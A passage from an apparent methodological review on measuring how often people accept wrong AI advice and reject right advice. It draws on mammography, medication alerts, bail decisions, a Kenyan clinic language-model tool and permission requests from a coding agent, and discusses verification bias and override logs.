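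It is less clear that clinicians defer to machines more than to people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whatever the label. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers of mammograms were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion if it came from an AI, and their odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high. Data on how well people check a colleague's work might therefore provide a reasonable stopgap estimate of *a*, though the breast screening result suggests that this estimate could be too high.

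### Differences between individual readers

Experience reduced errors after wrong advice in most of these studies, but by very different amounts. In 2025, Jabbour and colleagues found that wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians, but they did not test the difference between the groups for significance. Accuracy fell by 9 points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before and by 12 among the others. In a 2025 radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students.

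People with the same experience may also differ from one another, but these experiments can hardly measure it. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the eleven inexperienced readers' scores after wrong suggestions had a standard deviation of 14.0 points. If they all had the same 19.8% chance of being right on each of the 12 mammograms, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of √(0.198 × 0.802/12), or 11.5 points. In the two more experienced groups, the scores varied less than expected from chance. The individual scores are therefore little evidence that wrong suggestions mislead some radiologists more easily than others with the same experience.

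The evidence that readers differ in r is somewhat better. With 28 right suggestions per reader, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 7 or 8 points, and the two less experienced groups had 11.7 and 10.1. After removing the effect of chance, the standard deviation for the inexperienced readers is about 9 points. Their average r was 0.20, so some of them might reject right advice 10% of the time and others 30%. An average HEP would be too high for the former and too low for the latter, which matters if a single radiologist covers the night shift. Measuring one person's a to within 10 points takes about 100 cases of wrong advice, or more than 300 mammograms if the advice is wrong as often as in this experiment.

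AI can also make readers agree more with each other. Among the eight pathologists who read throat biopsies, average pairwise agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is good for patients when the AI is right, but when it is wrong, a second pathologist who sees the same output may repeat the first one's mistake. An analyst therefore should not multiply their error rates as if they were independent.

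### From the experiment to the clinic

Wrong advice was far more frequent in most of these experiments than it would be in routine use. It made up 30% of the suggestions in the mammography experiment after the training set and appeared in half of the cases in several others, compared with 2.3% of readings in the lung trial. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives this as one reason not to apply the mammography figures directly to practice. As in the online experiments, frequent mistakes may make people more suspicious than they would be at work. But Kim, Schramm and colleagues first showed five correct examples to encourage trust, much as Dratsch and colleagues had done.

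Disease is also more common in the experiments. At least ten of the 20 brain scans contained an aneurysm, while about 2% of people have one. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a list with more cancers than usual may subconsciously shift a radiologist's threshold for calling something abnormal. A radiologist who expects disease will probably accept more false alarms and overlook fewer tumours that the AI missed. If so, the experiments overstate a for false alarms and understate it for missed warnings. Kim, Schramm and colleagues tested only false alarms, although many of their radiologists trusted the software's sensitivity and were not very worried about what it might miss.

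Participants in an experiment know that nobody's health depends on their answers. Jabbour and colleagues note that clinicians may feel more pressure to be accurate with real patients, which could change how much they rely on AI. This pressure would not necessarily make them accept less of its advice. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up a finding the AI had marked, even if they doubted it. Another pointed out that a radiologist who disagrees with the AI has to justify this to the doctor who ordered the scan. Both concerns would raise a for false alarms in the clinic and lower r.

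Clinicians at work usually have more information than the experiments provide. The radiologists in the aneurysm study learned a patient's age only if they asked, and the residents in the breast study had no images. Earlier scans or a colleague's opinion could help them catch wrong advice, but interruptions and long worklists would make it harder.

These influences point in different directions, and their sizes are unknown. To measure the net effect, researchers would have to compare how the same clinicians respond to the same kinds of AI error in an experiment and in their daily work, which none of these studies did. The studies also cover a limited range of tasks. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, notes that no comparable experiment has exposed sonographers to deliberately wrong advice during live scanning, where they also choose which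 images to capture and therefore what they can check the advice against.

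## Deciding which assisted decisions were wrong

Researchers who run a reader study pick the cases and know the correct answers beforehand. In ordinary work the correct answer comes later, if at all, and someone has to find it before anyone can call a decision an error. If the reference standard for judging decisions is wrong, or covers only some of them, the human error probability (HEP) will be wrong.

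### Where the truth comes from

The most trusted reference is usually a later, better test, such as a biopsy after a suspicious scan. Its main weakness is that few people get it. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a 2026 review of thyroid nodules, notes that tissue diagnoses generally exist only for nodules that surgeons removed. The studies it reviewed left out nodules that doctors only watched, which were presumably more often benign.

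Follow-up can cover patients whom nobody would biopsy. A cancer registry shows which women with a normal mammogram later received a diagnosis, but a short follow-up misses slow tumours, and a long one picks up tumours that did not exist when the mammogram was taken. Some studies use follow-up for some patients and a better test for others. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes one example, PIOPED, an evaluation of lung scans for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had angiography, the reference test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of an embolism during follow-up. A small clot that dissolved by itself could count as a miss in the first group and as a correct "normal" in the second.

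If there is no better test, researchers often ask a panel of experts to decide the correct answer, but the panel can't see what the images don't show. In the aneurysm study from the previous section, two experts decided the correct answers from the same type of MR scan that the radiologists read. Catheter angiography, which is more reliable, was available for only one case. Kim and colleagues point out that their most senior reader, working without AI, agreed with the experts completely. This shows that experienced people read these scans alike, but all three would have missed an aneurysm that the scans didn't show.

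In a simulator, every run gets a score, so no errors go unchecked. But the score depends on the criterion for success. At Halden, one slow crew counted as a failure or a success according to whether a time limit applied.

### Misses that nobody looked for

Suppose doctors make 10,000 readings with AI advice, and 100 of the patients are ill. The hospital checks every patient the doctors flag but only 10% of the rest.

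| | Ill | Healthy | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 400 | All 480 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,500 | 952 of 9,520 |

About 2 of the 20 misses are found. Calculating error rates from only the checked cases leads to verification bias. The checked cases include 82 ill patients, 2 of them missed, so the miss rate appears to be 2.4% when it is actually 20%. The false alarm rate appears too high, at 30% (400 of the 1,350 checked healthy patients) instead of 4% (400 of all 9,900 healthy patients).

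The usual correction comes from Begg and Greenes. Each checked case stands for all the similar cases that nobody checked, so the 2 misses found in a 10% sample stand for 2/0.1 = 20. The miss rate is then 20/(80 + 20), or 20%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) applies the same method to an invented screening programme with 500 patients, and the miss rate rises from an apparent 9% to 43%. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980 and found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them.

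The correction works only if, among patients with the same recorded result, the ill are no more likely to be checked than the healthy. Checking a random sample ensures this, but in ordinary practice patients who come back with symptoms get more tests. If the missed patients in the example were three times as likely to be checked, 6 misses would be found, and the correction would scale these up to 60, giving a miss rate of 43%. An analyst can fix this by weighting patients with and without symptoms separately, but only if someone recorded the symptoms.

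Even with perfect random sampling, a count of 2 gives an imprecise estimate. Its 95% interval is about 0.24 to 7.2, which corresponds to 2 to 72 total misses and a miss rate of 3% to 47%. There is also a 12% chance (0.9^20) that the sample contains none of the 20 misses, which would make the corrected miss rate zero.

Cronin and Vickers examined a published study of a test for cervical cancer in which 122 of 435 women had the reference examination. Among those 122, no one with a negative test was ill. The study reported a corrected sensitivity (the share of ill patients that the test detects) of 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. In Cronin and Vickers' simulations, a study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the reference test was about as precise as a study of 100 people who all had it.

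### When AI advice affects who gets checked

When a person decides with AI advice, either the AI's output or the person's decision can lead to a check. Suppose a hospital follows up every patient the reader flags and few others.

| AI | Reader | Checked? | If the patient is ill | If the patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | Yes | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
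| Flags | Does not flag | Rarely | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected |
| Does not flag | Flags | Yes | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected |
| Does not flag | Does not flag | Rarely | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted |

Checking only the cases flagged by the reader severely distorts the estimate of a, the wrong-advice acceptance rate. In the first section's example, people accepted 30% of false flags and 80% of missed warnings, so a was 0.40 overall. With these checks, the hospital would discover a false flag only if the reader accepted it, and a missed warning only if the reader caught it. The acceptance rate would therefore appear to be 100% for false flags and zero for missed warnings. In 10,000 decisions, the hospital would find 120 accepted false flags and 20 caught warnings, so the pooled a would appear to be 120/140, or 0.86.

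If the hospital also rechecks patients whom the AI flagged and the reader dismissed, it will find the errors that came from rejecting correct advice, but it will still miss those that came from trusting the AI when it flagged nothing. Suppose the AI flagged 5 of the 20 missed patients, and the hospital rechecks every dismissed flag but only 2% of the cases that neither the AI nor the reader flagged. It will find all 5 patients whom the AI flagged and probably none of the other 15, and may conclude that its radiologists should trust the AI more.

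Breast screening programmes already let AI scores influence how closely people look. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies covering about a million examinations. In some of the designs, no radiologist reads the examinations with the lowest scores. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, two radiologists read the examinations with the highest score and one read the rest. A cancer with a low score therefore had fewer chances of being found. Sossavi and colleagues call verification bias the main limitation of these studies, because only seven linked women with normal results to a cancer registry. (Elsewhere they write that eleven linked every examination to its final outcome, so the exact number is unclear.)

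### When the reference depends on the AI

The AI can also influence the reference answers. A panel that has seen the AI's output may accept some of its mistakes, and is most likely to do so in the cases that misled the reader. In the first section's example of 10,000 decisions, the AI gave wrong advice in 500, and people accepted it in 200 of those. Suppose the panel accepts 150 of the 500 mistakes, including 120 of the 200 that readers accepted. Those 120 errors then count as correct decisions, and the measured value of a falls from 0.40 (200/500) to 0.23 (80/350). In the other 30 cases, readers correctly rejected the advice, but their decisions now count as errors.

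The remedy is to hide the AI's output from the panel. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a 2026 reporting guideline, recommends that researchers state whether they did so. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity*, only 14 of 34 studies reported blinding for the reference standard.

Blinding doesn't help if the AI learned from the same kind of expert who sits on the panel. For example, *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a 2026 review, covers 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 33 of them, the reference standard was a human reading of the same image that the AI received, and only eight used a reference independent of that image. The review also cites work on cadaver jaws in which a single digital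 radiograph showed 27% of the lesions that microscopic examination found, while a type of CT scan showed 89%.

If dentists label the training radiographs, other dentists use the AI, and a third group of dentists judges the results from the same radiographs, all three groups will tend to miss the same lesions. When the AI and the judges both miss a lesion, the judges count a dentist who accepts the AI's advice as correct, which makes a too low. They count a dentist who rightly suspects the lesion as rejecting right advice, which makes r, the right-advice rejection rate, too high.

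### Outcomes that the decision hides

In some fields, the decision determines whether anyone can find out if it was wrong. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it while advising a company on using machine learning for microloans. Repayment records showed whether the loan officers or the AI had been right when the officers had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but no such records existed for loans that the officers had refused and the AI would have approved.

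Lakkaraju and colleagues use the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. If a judge releases 90% of defendants, an analyst can observe outcomes for that 90%. The analyst can then have a model pick more people to detain from those released, until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compare the two failure rates. This requires both judges to see similar defendants. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in missing outcomes from the experts' decisions where the experts consistently agree. That is reasonable if they agree because they are right, but any mistake they share becomes part of the ground truth.

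The most detailed application to assisted decisions is a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from the trial on 1,891 first arrests. A risk score based on age and criminal history recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit, and the researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. In the 948 cases with advice, the decisions were as follows.

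| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Cases | Behaviour after release without bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 543 | Observed |
| Cash bail | Release | 162 | Observed |
| Release | Cash bail | 70 | Not observed |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 173 | Not observed |

The judge rejected 162 of the 335 recommendations for bail, and later records show how many of those 162 people caused trouble. Nobody can say how many of the 173 people given bail on the algorithm's recommendation would have behaved well without it. Those are the cases in which the judge accepted wrong advice, so *a* is unknown.

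The effect of the advice on errors is easier to obtain. Because of the randomisation, the share of people who would behave well if released should be the same with and without advice. Each of these people was either released or wrongly given bail, and only those released can be identified from the records. If the judge correctly releases 60% of all defendants without advice and 58% with it (illustrative figures), the advice must have increased wrongful bail by 2 percentage points, although both rates of wrongful bail remain unknown. This works only if the advice affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, so the judge must not tell them about it. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the overall error rate.

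In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists with AI found 244 cancers among 39,996 women, and those without it found 203 among 40,024. Both groups should have contained about the same number of cancers, so AI support probably prevented about 41 misses, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 80. The count of detected cancers can't show how many each group missed, which is needed to calculate a human error probability (HEP).

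When even the difference between two error rates can't be estimated, an analyst can report bounds on it. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this to compare the judge with the algorithm acting alone, which was not tested in the trial. The doubtful cases are those in which the judge set bail and the algorithm would not have. In the group without advice, these were 89 of 943, or 9.4%. Either the judge or the algorithm was wrong in each of them, so the possible values of the difference span twice that share, about 19 percentage points. Using both groups and the background data on each case narrows the range. The resulting bounds showed that the algorithm alone would impose unnecessary bail more often than the judge.

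### A reference that is wrong 2% of the time

All of this assumes that a check, once someone makes it, gives the right answer. Suppose instead that the reference is wrong in 2% of cases and the true HEP is 1%. If the two kinds of error are independent and there are only two possible answers, the decision and the reference disagree in

0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0296

of cases. About two thirds of these disagreements are the reference's fault. An analyst who knows the 2% exactly can subtract it and recover the HEP as (0.0296 − 0.02)/(1 − 2 × 0.02) = 0.01. But if the reference was really wrong 1% of the time, the same disagreements imply an HEP of 2%, and if it was wrong 2.5% of the time, they imply 0.5%. Without the assumption of independence, 3% disagreement and a 2% reference error are compatible with any HEP between 1% and 5%. Disagreements alone therefore can't establish an HEP that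 is smaller than the reference's own error rate.

Errors in the reference distort a more than r, even though r is smaller. In the first section's example, a 2% reference error turns 190 of the 9,500 pieces of right advice into apparent failures, and people had accepted almost all of them. Together with the 490 real failures that are still labelled correctly, this gives 680 apparent failures, of which people accepted about 380. The estimate of a rises from 0.40 to 0.56, while r stays at about 0.03. Because advice failures are rare, even a few mislabelled cases make up a large share of the apparent failures, and this share grows as the AI improves.

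### What better checking costs

To keep a panel blind to the AI's marks, someone has to remove the marks, the reader's report and the final decision from each case before the panel begins, because the report may mention the marks and the decision often reveals them. Several experts must then read cases the hospital had already finished.

Latent class models don't require a perfect reference, because they estimate the truth from the pattern of agreement between several imperfect tests. Three yes-or-no tests produce eight patterns of answers and therefore seven independent proportions, which are just enough to solve for the seven unknowns (how common the disease is, and the miss and false alarm rates of each test). The simplest version assumes that, for a given true answer, the tests make their mistakes independently. This assumption fails when a reader has seen the AI's output, and it may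 fail for unaided readers too. In the lung pathology trial from the previous section, when pathologists gave the AI's wrong diagnosis, they had usually been wrong without the AI as well. The model would count many of these shared mistakes as correct and so underestimate the error rates of both the AI and the pathologists.

Many more specialised corrections exist. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a 2019 review, counts 51 methods for studies in which some patients lack a reference test, and sorts them partly by their assumptions about why the tests are missing. Researchers can seldom tell from the data which assumption is right.

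Bounds need no such assumption but can be too wide to be useful. In the Wisconsin trial, the outcome was observable for about three quarters of cases. In the hospital example, nobody checked 8,568 of the 9,520 unflagged patients. The miss rate would be 2.4% if all 8,568 were healthy and 99% if all were ill.

A random audit of unflagged cases avoids this problem but takes about 476 checks to find each miss. With five times as many readings, an audit at the same rate would find about ten misses and narrow the interval for the miss rate from 3–47% to 11–31%, but it would take 4,760 checks, which is out of the question for an invasive test. A hospital could instead have a blind panel reread the sampled images, but a panel that is wrong 2% of the time would wrongly report misses in about 19 of the 950 healthy patients in the original sample, in addition to the 2 real misses. Every patient the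 panel marks would then need the definitive test, and any misses the panel also overlooked would remain uncounted.

Auditors can make do with fewer checks by sampling suspicious cases more heavily, as long as they record the sampling rates and weight the results. They can use the AI's marks to choose those cases. Suppose that readers dismissed the AI's marks on 500 of the 9,520 unflagged patients. Checking all 500 and 5% of the others takes about as many checks as the original 10% audit. If 16 of the 20 misses are among the 500, the standard error of the estimated total falls from about 13 misses to 9. If only 8 are, it rises to 15, because most of the misses are in the group that auditors sample at only 5%. Sampling by the AI's marks therefore gives a better estimate of how often people reject correct warnings, but to learn how often they go along with the AI when it misses something, auditors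 have to check cases in which the AI found nothing.

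## Override and acceptance logs from deployed systems

Hospitals, clinics and software companies store records of far more assisted decisions than a laboratory could pay for. When a doctor prescribes a drug and the software warns of an interaction, the log typically records the alert, the time, whether the doctor changed the order, and sometimes a reason chosen from a menu. An override is a recorded decision to dismiss or depart from the advice, whether or not that decision was right.

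The log usually doesn't show whether the advice was right for that patient, or whether the doctor read it. A doctor who closes a warning unread leaves the same entry as one who checks the patient's chart and then decides against the advice.

### From an override rate to error rates

Suppose doctors override 900 of 1,000 alerts and accept the other 100. Experts then review the charts and conclude that the doctors should have accepted 180 of the alerts they overrode and overridden 10 of the alerts they accepted.

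| | Alert was right | Alert was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Accepted | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The right-advice rejection rate is r = 180/270 = 0.67, and the wrong-advice acceptance rate is a = 10/730 = 0.014. Neither can be calculated from the 90% override rate alone. If the experts had found 45 wrongful overrides and 30 wrongful acceptances, r would be 45/115, or 0.39, and a would be 30/885, or 0.034, but the override rate would still be 90%.

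Published reviews often report the share of overrides that were inappropriate, here 180/900 or 20%. This is much lower than r because its denominator includes the 720 alerts that doctors were right to dismiss. Calculating r also requires the number of accepted alerts that were right, but reviewers seldom check accepted alerts (a case of verification bias). If acceptances are rare, this missing number can't change r much. With 180 wrongful overrides and 100 acceptances, r is at least 180/280, or 0.64, even if every accepted alert was right.

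Alert logs also leave out the warnings that the software failed to give. If it missed 50 dangerous prescriptions in the same period and the doctors went ahead with all of them, *a* would be 60/780, or 0.077. That is more than five times the figure from the alerts alone.

### Medication alerts that experts reviewed

Medication alerts mostly follow fixed rules instead of machine learning, but they have the longest record of expert review. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, compared 23 studies in which average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. Two of the studies were by Nanji and colleagues, and the table shows the results of the one on outpatients, which covers 2009 to 2011. The last column is calculated from the published percentages and assumes that every accepted alert was right.

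| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged inappropriate | Lowest possible r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 8% | 0.22 |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 88% | 0.57 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 18% | 0.07 |
| Patient's age | 79% | 61% | 0.70 |
| Poor kidney function | 78% | 88% | 0.76 |
| Drug not on the preferred list | 85% | 43% | 0.71 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, but the reviewers thought most of the allergy overrides were right and most of the kidney overrides were wrong. A single override rate for "medication alerts" would hide this difference.

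The verdicts depend heavily on the reviewers' criteria. In Nanji and colleagues' other study, set in a teaching hospital, reviewers judged 38% of the drug interaction overrides inappropriate, compared with 88% in the outpatient study. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 interaction alerts from primary care practices in the same three years as the outpatient study. Doctors accepted 40% of the alerts, and reviewers judged 158 of 496 sampled overrides inappropriate, or 32%. That implies an r of at least 0.32. However, the sample came from the 62 providers with the highest override rates, so it may not represent other providers.

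*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that physicians overrode 3,221 of 4,120 kidney alerts. Reviewers examined 289 of the overrides and considered 204 inappropriate. Most of the appropriate ones involved a temporary drop or fluctuation in kidney function. If the sample is representative, r is at least 0.72, and a could be anywhere from 0 to 0.49 because nobody knows how many of the 899 accepted alerts were wrong.

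Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely. Poly and colleagues report kappa values between 0.79 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. As with expert panels, such agreement doesn't prove that the criteria were right.

### When a radiologist reads a suspicious mammogram as normal

The German PRAIM study provides unusually detailed counts of what radiologists do when an AI contradicts them. In the national screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either finds it suspicious, a conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered 461,818 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used viewing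 software with AI.

The software tagged a little over half of all examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it scored as most suspicious. If a radiologist read one of these as normal, an alert marked the suspicious region, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. This happened in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts (48%) and rejected 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

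Suppose an alert counts as right only if the woman had cancer. Of the accepted alerts, 204 were then right and 873 wrong. The rejected alerts have no published cancer count, so the rates depend on an assumption:

| Cancers among the 1,156 rejected alerts | Wrong alerts accepted | Right alerts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0 |
| Half as common as among accepted alerts (about 109) | 0.45 | 0.35 |
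| As common as among accepted alerts (about 219) | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The acceptance rate for wrong alerts hardly changes, while the rejection rate for right alerts could range from zero to about a half, or higher if the rejected alerts contained more cancers. Eisemann and colleagues expect a follow-up of two to three years to show whether the rejections were correct. The number of wrong alerts that radiologists accepted also depends on the definition of a right alert, and falls from 873 to 536 if every alert that led to a recall counts as right.

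These figures are like the switching rates from the online experiments, because an alert appeared only after a radiologist had disagreed with the AI. The full a and r would also include the 1,726 suspicious examinations that triggered no alert, presumably because the radiologist using the AI software had already marked them as suspicious.

For the "normal" tags, r is easier to estimate. The software tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI group as normal, and 8,032 of these still went to a conference, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists therefore departed from a correct "normal" tag about 5% of the time. This slightly overstates how often they rejected advice, because the second radiologist often worked without the AI and didn't see the tag. To estimate a, an analyst would need to know how many cancers both the software and the radiologists passed as normal, and these appear only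 in later diagnoses.

After adjustment for differences between the groups, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The AI seems to have helped, although nobody yet knows how many correct alerts the radiologists rejected.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Since 2024 it has used AI Consult, a tool that sends the notes from a visit to an OpenAI language model and shows the clinician the model's comments. In the first version, the clinician had to click a button to get the comments.

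*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The records contained the clinician's first notes, the model's advice and the final notes, so the reviewers could see what had changed. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits. Clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of these fully and 42 partly, and did not act on 48. Thus a is 0.22 if only full adoption counts as acceptance and 0.58 if partial adoption counts too. Some clinicians may have had the same harmful idea before they saw the advice. The reviewers found no patient who came to harm as a result.

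Clinicians seem to have used good advice less. Among the visits where the reviewers saw a risk in the clinician's first notes, they judged that the advice had reduced it in 118, about a fifth. They also thought the model had addressed the clinical issues in nearly every visit, which would make r roughly 0.8.

Penda's quality team had earlier audited 100 cases from the same version and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could rate. Agweyu and colleagues' reviewers found that 7.8% of the advice was harmful. At that rate, about eight of the 99 cases should have contained harmful advice, and the chance of finding none would be below 1 in 1,000. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for harm, although the advice may also have changed between the reviews.

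The second version checks the notes automatically and returns a green, yellow or red result. A red result opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 57 clinicians who saw these results with 49 whose software produced the results but hid them. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

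Penda measured compliance by the share of visits "left in red", meaning the last result in at least one category was red. In the first weeks, this share was 35% to 40% both for clinicians who saw the alerts and for those who didn't, so the visible alerts were having little effect. After Penda made the tool faster and began coaching clinicians, the share fell to 20% among those who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

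The hidden results also show that an alert can clear without anyone reading it. In the group without visible alerts, 45% to 50% of visits began with a red result but only about 40% ended with one, probably because clinicians completed their notes in the normal course of the visit. An ordinary log would have counted the cleared results as accepted advice.

Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. They found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment plan was left in red, so clinicians who ignored a red alert were sometimes right. They also found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the final treatment result was green. The tool reviews a plan the clinician has already made, so an error that gets a green result will usually stand, and *a* is probably close to 1 for these missed warnings. But the raters often disagreed (kappa was 0.22 for treatment errors),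 so some of these apparent errors may be the raters' mistakes.

Overall, clinicians with visible alerts made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors. The share of patients who said they were not feeling better was 3.8% with alerts and 4.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda in which experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified.

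Those totals are enough to calculate a range for r, because at most 82 of the decisions in any category can belong to alerts that were neutral or wrong. The range depends on what counts as rejecting right advice:

| What counts as a rejection | r |
|---|---|
| The clinician did not follow the advice at all | 0.16 to 0.25 |
| The clinician did not follow it fully | 0.79 to 0.88 |
| The experts considered the decision unjustified | 0.69 to 0.78 |

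Counting partial adherence as acceptance would therefore give an r of about 0.2, but the experts evidently thought that following part of the advice was often not enough. Clinicians who had followed the advice fully or partly made at least 484 of the decisions that the experts called unjustified. The totals place no limits on a, since the clinicians could have followed all 42 bad alerts or none of them.

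Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Failures were so rare that most of the decisions the experts criticised can't have led to one within two weeks. An analyst who looked only at patient outcomes would miss nearly all of these errors.

### Approval rates for a coding agent

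Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on the user's computer, often after asking for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of its plans for a piece of work.

Suppose that 20 of 10,000 requested commands are dangerous and that users reject 300 of the requests. They could have rejected all 20 dangerous commands or none of them, so a could be anything from 0 to 1, but r is at most 300/9,980, or about 0.03. A high approval rate can therefore rule out frequent rejection of safe commands, but it doesn't show how often users approve dangerous ones. The 39% is not an error rate for plans either, since a user may reject a sound plan after changing their mind about what to build.

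To measure a, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. 143 testers rejected it, so a was 910/1,053, or 0.86. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users, who might be more careful. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, so an independent repetition would make them more convincing.

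### When the recorded response is misleading

A doctor can follow an alert without changing the order on screen. In Poly and colleagues' review, "will monitor as recommended" and "will adjust dose as recommended" are among the most common reasons for overriding interaction alerts. If the doctor does so later, the log has counted compliance as an override, which makes r too high. Logs can also miss real overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many doctors changed an order after an alert and then entered the original prescription again. The study counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override. Linking each alert to later orders and test results would catch both kinds of mistake.

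At Penda, some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. An alert at that point is hard to act on, so a clinician may leave it red even while agreeing with it. Analysts should count late alerts separately, because the remedy for them is faster software or a different routine.

Clinicians don't always see the AI's advice. Some German radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI software and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because the AI software at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. The group without AI included 3,140 examinations that the software scored as suspicious enough for the safety net, but a radiologist who read one of these as normal got no alert. At Penda, clinicians requested advice from the first version in only 47% of consultations. Usage data alone can't explain why they didn't ask in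 the rest, so *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) combined the data with interviews and other accounts from 42 staff.

Coding agents have a similar gap. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and that nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance. The 97% covers only the requests that users still see. Users who answer requests may be more cautious than those who have switched them off, so the figure can't be extended to all commands.

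**Habitual dismissal.** In the kidney alert study, prescribers who triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among the others. Habit is a more likely explanation than less useful alerts. If these prescribers had received less useful alerts, we would expect more of their overrides to be appropriate, but the heaviest overriders' overrides were appropriate slightly less often than those of the rest.

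Response times can help distinguish habit from judgement. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with a safety net alert and 16 seconds on those tagged normal, so they probably looked at the alerts before rejecting half of them. Observing and interviewing people can reveal reasons that a log omits, although people may read alerts more carefully when someone is watching. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed and then interviewed prescribers on three English cardiology wards, who overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

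Software updates make it risky to combine data from different periods. The PRAIM software was updated ten times during the study, and three of those updates changed the AI models, yet the published alert counts cover the whole period. At Penda, clinicians disliked about 13% of the comments they rated in the first two weeks and 4% to 7% in later weeks, after staff had revised the instructions to the model. If each log entry recorded the software version, an analyst could estimate a and r separately for each version, although a short-lived version might produce very few advice failures.

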